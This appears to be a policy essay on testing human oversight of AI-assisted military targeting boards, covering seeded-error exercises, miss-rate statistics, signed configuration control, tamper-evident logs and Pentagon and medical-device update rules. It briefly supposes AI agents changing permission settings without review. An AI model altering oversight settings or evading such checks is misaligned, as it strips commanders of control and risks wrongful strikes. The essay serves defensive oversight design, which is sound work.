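Monthly totals of nominations and refusals would reveal more than any of the three armed forces publishes now, but they would not show whether officers refuse the right targets. A refusal rate mixes how often the software is wrong, how often officers catch its mistakes and how often they refuse valid targets:

refusal rate = (share wrong × catch rate) + (share valid × false-refusal rate)

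Suppose two headquarters each refuse ten of 1,000 strike nominations. At the first, ten nominations are wrong and the officers catch all of them. At the second, 100 are wrong and the officers catch ten. Both headquarters have the same refusal rate, but the second approves 90 wrong strikes.

Testers can distinguish these two headquarters by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among other cases. Suppose officers catch 60 per cent of seeded errors in an exercise and refuse 1 per cent of valid targets. If they refuse 3 per cent of real nominations, then about 3.4 per cent of all real nominations are wrong ((0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01)). Of every 1,000 nominations, about 34 are wrong and the officers approve about 14 of those. The estimate holds only if real mistakes are about as easy to spot as the seeded ones.

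### Running the test

1. List every setting that affects what an officer may see, approve, change or stop. The list includes modes, thresholds, account roles, deadlines, batch limits, model versions and the write access of AI agents.
2. Record the authorised value of each setting. Then log in with an ordinary officer's account and try each action, because the software may permit more or less than the written orders do.
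3. Prepare seeded errors and valid targets, and decide beforehand what results would count as a pass.
4. Run the exercise with the usual staff, queue and interruptions, including the busiest hour.
5. Change some settings without announcing it. For example, make unanswered nominations go ahead instead of waiting.
6. Have officers stop simulated strikes over the communication links they would really use.
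7. Repeat the relevant parts after each material change.

The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the system makes, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher or one drone report that appears as two sources. They should also be detectable from the file. If every image was taken before a school was built on the site, an officer may check the file properly and still approve the target. Such cases are worth including, but testers should count them separately because they test the data more than the officer.

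Airports already use a version of this method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. The Department of Defense could use it in the test sessions that its *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for, where actual operators perform end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment. Testers would have to develop some of the measures themselves, because the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes existing measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

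| Measure | Calculation | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Seeded errors refused or sent back ÷ seeded errors shown | Seeded cards that look unusual |
| False refusals | Valid targets refused ÷ valid targets shown | Officers who refuse more because they know it is a test |
| Time per case | The median, and the time for the fastest tenth | Cards left open while the officer does something else |
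| Changes noticed | Changes reported before they affected a case ÷ changes made | Officers who report changes all the time |
| Time to stop | Share of stop commands that arrive before the strike is irreversible | Links that work better in the exercise than in war |

Some shifts should have no changes, to measure how often officers report changes that did not happen. Officers should know that exercises may contain hidden changes, but not when they will occur. Without this warning, they might stop trusting the board during real operations.

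Testers need to find out why each miss happened. Faas and colleagues draw on a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. An officer who could not open the image lacked knowledge, and one who had no refuse button lacked power. Training would fix neither problem. Shorter shifts might help an exhausted officer, while one who feared contradicting a general needs a commander who protects officers who refuse.

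### How many seeded errors are enough

If officers miss each seeded error independently with probability p, they catch all n errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. At any higher miss rate, officers would miss at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

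| Seeded errors, none missed | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A headquarters that wants to claim a miss rate below 1 per cent therefore needs its officers to catch about 300 seeded errors without a miss. The approximation is poor for small tests (it gives 30 per cent for ten errors) but accurate from about 30 errors upwards. If officers miss one error, the headquarters needs a test of 473 to support the same claim, and if they miss two, it needs 628. Testers have to fix the number in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks good.

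Even good officers will often fail the 300-error test. If they miss one error in 200, well below 1 per cent, they have only a 22 per cent chance of catching all 300. Officers who resemble the West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, would have practically no chance. They might miss 24 of the 300, which would put their true miss rate between roughly 5 and 12 per cent. That result is still useful because the headquarters can compare it with the miss rate after a change to the screen or workload.

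The cases are also rarely independent. If 30 officers each see ten seeded errors, one careless officer can account for several misses. With a correlation of 0.1 between the same officer's results, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 158 independent ones (300 ÷ 1.9), and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent.

Tests with hidden setting changes give much weaker statistics, because a crew that has just discovered one change will look for the next. If testers make 20 changes across different crews and the crews notice them all, the rate of missed changes could still be as high as 14 per cent. A headquarters shouldn't rely on such a result alone. It also needs to control who can change the settings.

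### Controlling changes to permissions

Suppose an administrator wants to change a setting from "after ten minutes, hold" to "after ten minutes, proceed". Under change control, the administrator can propose the change but not approve it. The proposal lists the old and new values, the reason for the change, the officers it affects and how to reverse it. A second person decides, preferably someone who answers for wrong strikes and isn't judged by the number of strikes per shift. This person can also start approving requests out of habit, so the procedure works best when limited to the few settings that affect permissions.

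The approver then digitally signs the new configuration file. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file and on a secret key that only the approver holds. When the target board loads the file, it checks the signature and rejects the file if anyone has altered it after signing. Unlike a fingerprint, the signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file. The administrator, the supplier and any AI agents must have no access to that key.

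Officers need to hear about the change before it takes effect, and so do those on the next shift. If the change causes trouble, the headquarters must be able to return to the previous signed version. Doing so does not undo what happened in the meantime, so nominations that went ahead under the new deadline need a fresh review if the strike has not yet taken place. The older version may also reopen a security hole that the update had closed.

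The log should be kept on a separate machine, where the board can add entries but not delete them. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before, so that removing an entry leaves a mismatch. This protects old entries, but faulty software could still send false ones or stop sending them. The separate machine should therefore raise an alarm if entries stop arriving and record the active settings independently.

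### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, covers all the department's software outside early research and development. It therefore applies to target boards, which the weapons directive does not cover. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that one of the instruction's central requirements is for a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions.

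This requirement depends on who made the change. If an AI coding tool rewrites the program behind the approve button, a person has to approve the new code. If a human administrator changes what happens at the deadline from "hold" to "proceed", the requirement does not apply, although the effect on officers may be greater. It is unclear whether the requirement would cover an AI agent that made the same change to the deadline setting, because the rule appears in a section about developing software.

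The instruction also supports change control more broadly by requiring a verifiable chain of custody for software, limited access rights and a means of recovery or return to an earlier version. Department of War components, such as the military services, must also set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, check them before deployment and monitor them during use. A component could use as a benchmark the share of seeded errors that officers catch, but it does not have to. The instruction requires notice to "appropriate stakeholders" when software detects bias in a model, but it does not similarly require anyone to tell operators that a model or setting has changed.

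The weapons directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is stricter about modes. It requires appropriate tests to show that changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing have not weakened critical safety features. The tests must also identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's testing director can order further tests of each new or revised state, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a test of the whole system. Such tests could expose a hazard like Patriot's, where taking the launchers off standby in automatic mode amounted to an order to fire.

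Modifications also need a legal review. Autonomous weapons that require senior approval need that approval again if their algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change substantially, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States, to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The article does not specify when a software update makes an existing weapon count as new.

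A week after NSPM-11 ordered an update of the weapons directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement.

The same presidential memorandum ordered standard methods for testing national security AI. Under section 5(f), the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit them to two White House officials. The White House required publication only "where appropriate", so the public may never learn whether the methods test operators as well as models. The memorandum also called for plans for an AI test range, which could host the exercises if Congress funds the range.

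Another recent order treats delay as a risk to weigh. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department's announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits the exemption to the same system, configuration and use. On a sensible reading, switching a system to automatic fire changes its configuration. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

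The memo also requires officials to send a joint task force a written explanation whenever they deny a request to use a counter-drone system. Sharing earlier test results and avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense when drones are attacking a base. But having to explain each denial gives these officials an incentive to approve requests, just as an officer who must fill in a form to refuse a target has an incentive to accept it.

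The Pentagon may also lack the staff to enforce its rules. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in October 2026 that the department had 378 uses of AI that February (*Artificial Intelligence*). The department's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO also surveyed officials building ten AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of those answers may improve.

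### How medical devices handle updates

American rules for medical devices offer a way to combine review with speed. A manufacturer must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the agency can also approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will test it and what harm it could do. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make the changes without a new application. The agency's guidance also recommends telling users that updates may alter how the device performs.

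| | Weapon under the 2023 directive | Target board under the 2026 instruction | Medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger for a new review | Any change after operational testing; senior approval for substantial changes to some autonomous weapons | AI-generated changes to critical functions | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Who reviews it | Officials within the Pentagon | People within the Pentagon component | The manufacturer first, then an outside regulator if the change is significant |
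| Changes approved in advance | Those within the scope of an earlier senior approval | No specific procedure | Those within an approved plan |

A headquarters could use the same approach for its target board. It might test thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each with enough reviewers, and let a commander switch among them during a battle. Moving to 0.6, or using 0.7 with too few reviewers, would need a new test. The approach is less reliable in war because enemies adapt. A threshold that worked in an exercise may perform badly once the enemy disguises lorries as launchers.

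### What testing costs

A realistic test needs many more cards than seeded errors. If one card in 50 is wrong, 300 seeded errors require 15,000 cards. A headquarters whose ten reviewers together handle 1,000 cards per eight-hour shift would need 15 shifts, or 1,200 hours of reviewers' time. Making one card in ten wrong cuts this to three shifts, but reviewers who keep finding errors will look harder for the next one.

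Frequent updates make the problem worse, because officers can't finish a 15-shift test on one version if the supplier changes the board every day. They also can't simply combine results from before and after a material change. The military can group updates into less frequent releases, or freeze the approval screen and its settings while other parts of the software keep improving. It can also accept a weaker claim, such as a miss rate below 5 per cent, which 60 seeded errors without a miss would support.

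Automated tests can fill some of the gaps. After each update, engineers can run the same stored images through the old and new models and compare the labels, but they cannot automate an officer's response this way. *Test Design Policies and Practices* (Beyrodt, 2023), a military test director's briefing, states that continuous operational testing of systems with AI "is not executable", but the briefing also includes repeat testing of the AI in later trials. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change their output. Testers therefore have to choose cases by the harm a mistake would cause.

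Testing also delays urgent fixes. Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 nominations per shift, a faulty update makes 100 of them wrong, and officers catch half of the errors. If the headquarters keeps using the faulty version while it tests the correction for 15 shifts, it will approve 750 wrong strikes. It should return to the last tested version at once and then test the correction. If no older version is safe to use, the commander may have to accept a partly tested correction for a limited time, with more reviewers and fewer nominations.

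Officers can also learn to recognise the tests, because seeded cards may all have tidy file names or use the same few images. The catch rate will then rise even if officers are no better at handling real mistakes. Before an exercise, testers can mix seeded cards with genuine ones and ask officers who won't take part to pick out the seeded cards from their format alone. If those officers do better than chance, the seeded cards need revising.

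Seeded test cards would be harder to anticipate if a few were added to real shifts, which would also spread the testing work over time. At two a day, a headquarters would collect 300 results in 150 days, provided the confirmation step did not change materially in that time. But approving a test card could then cause a real strike on a lorry. This method would be acceptable only if a barrier outside the board's software blocked every test target, even after approval.
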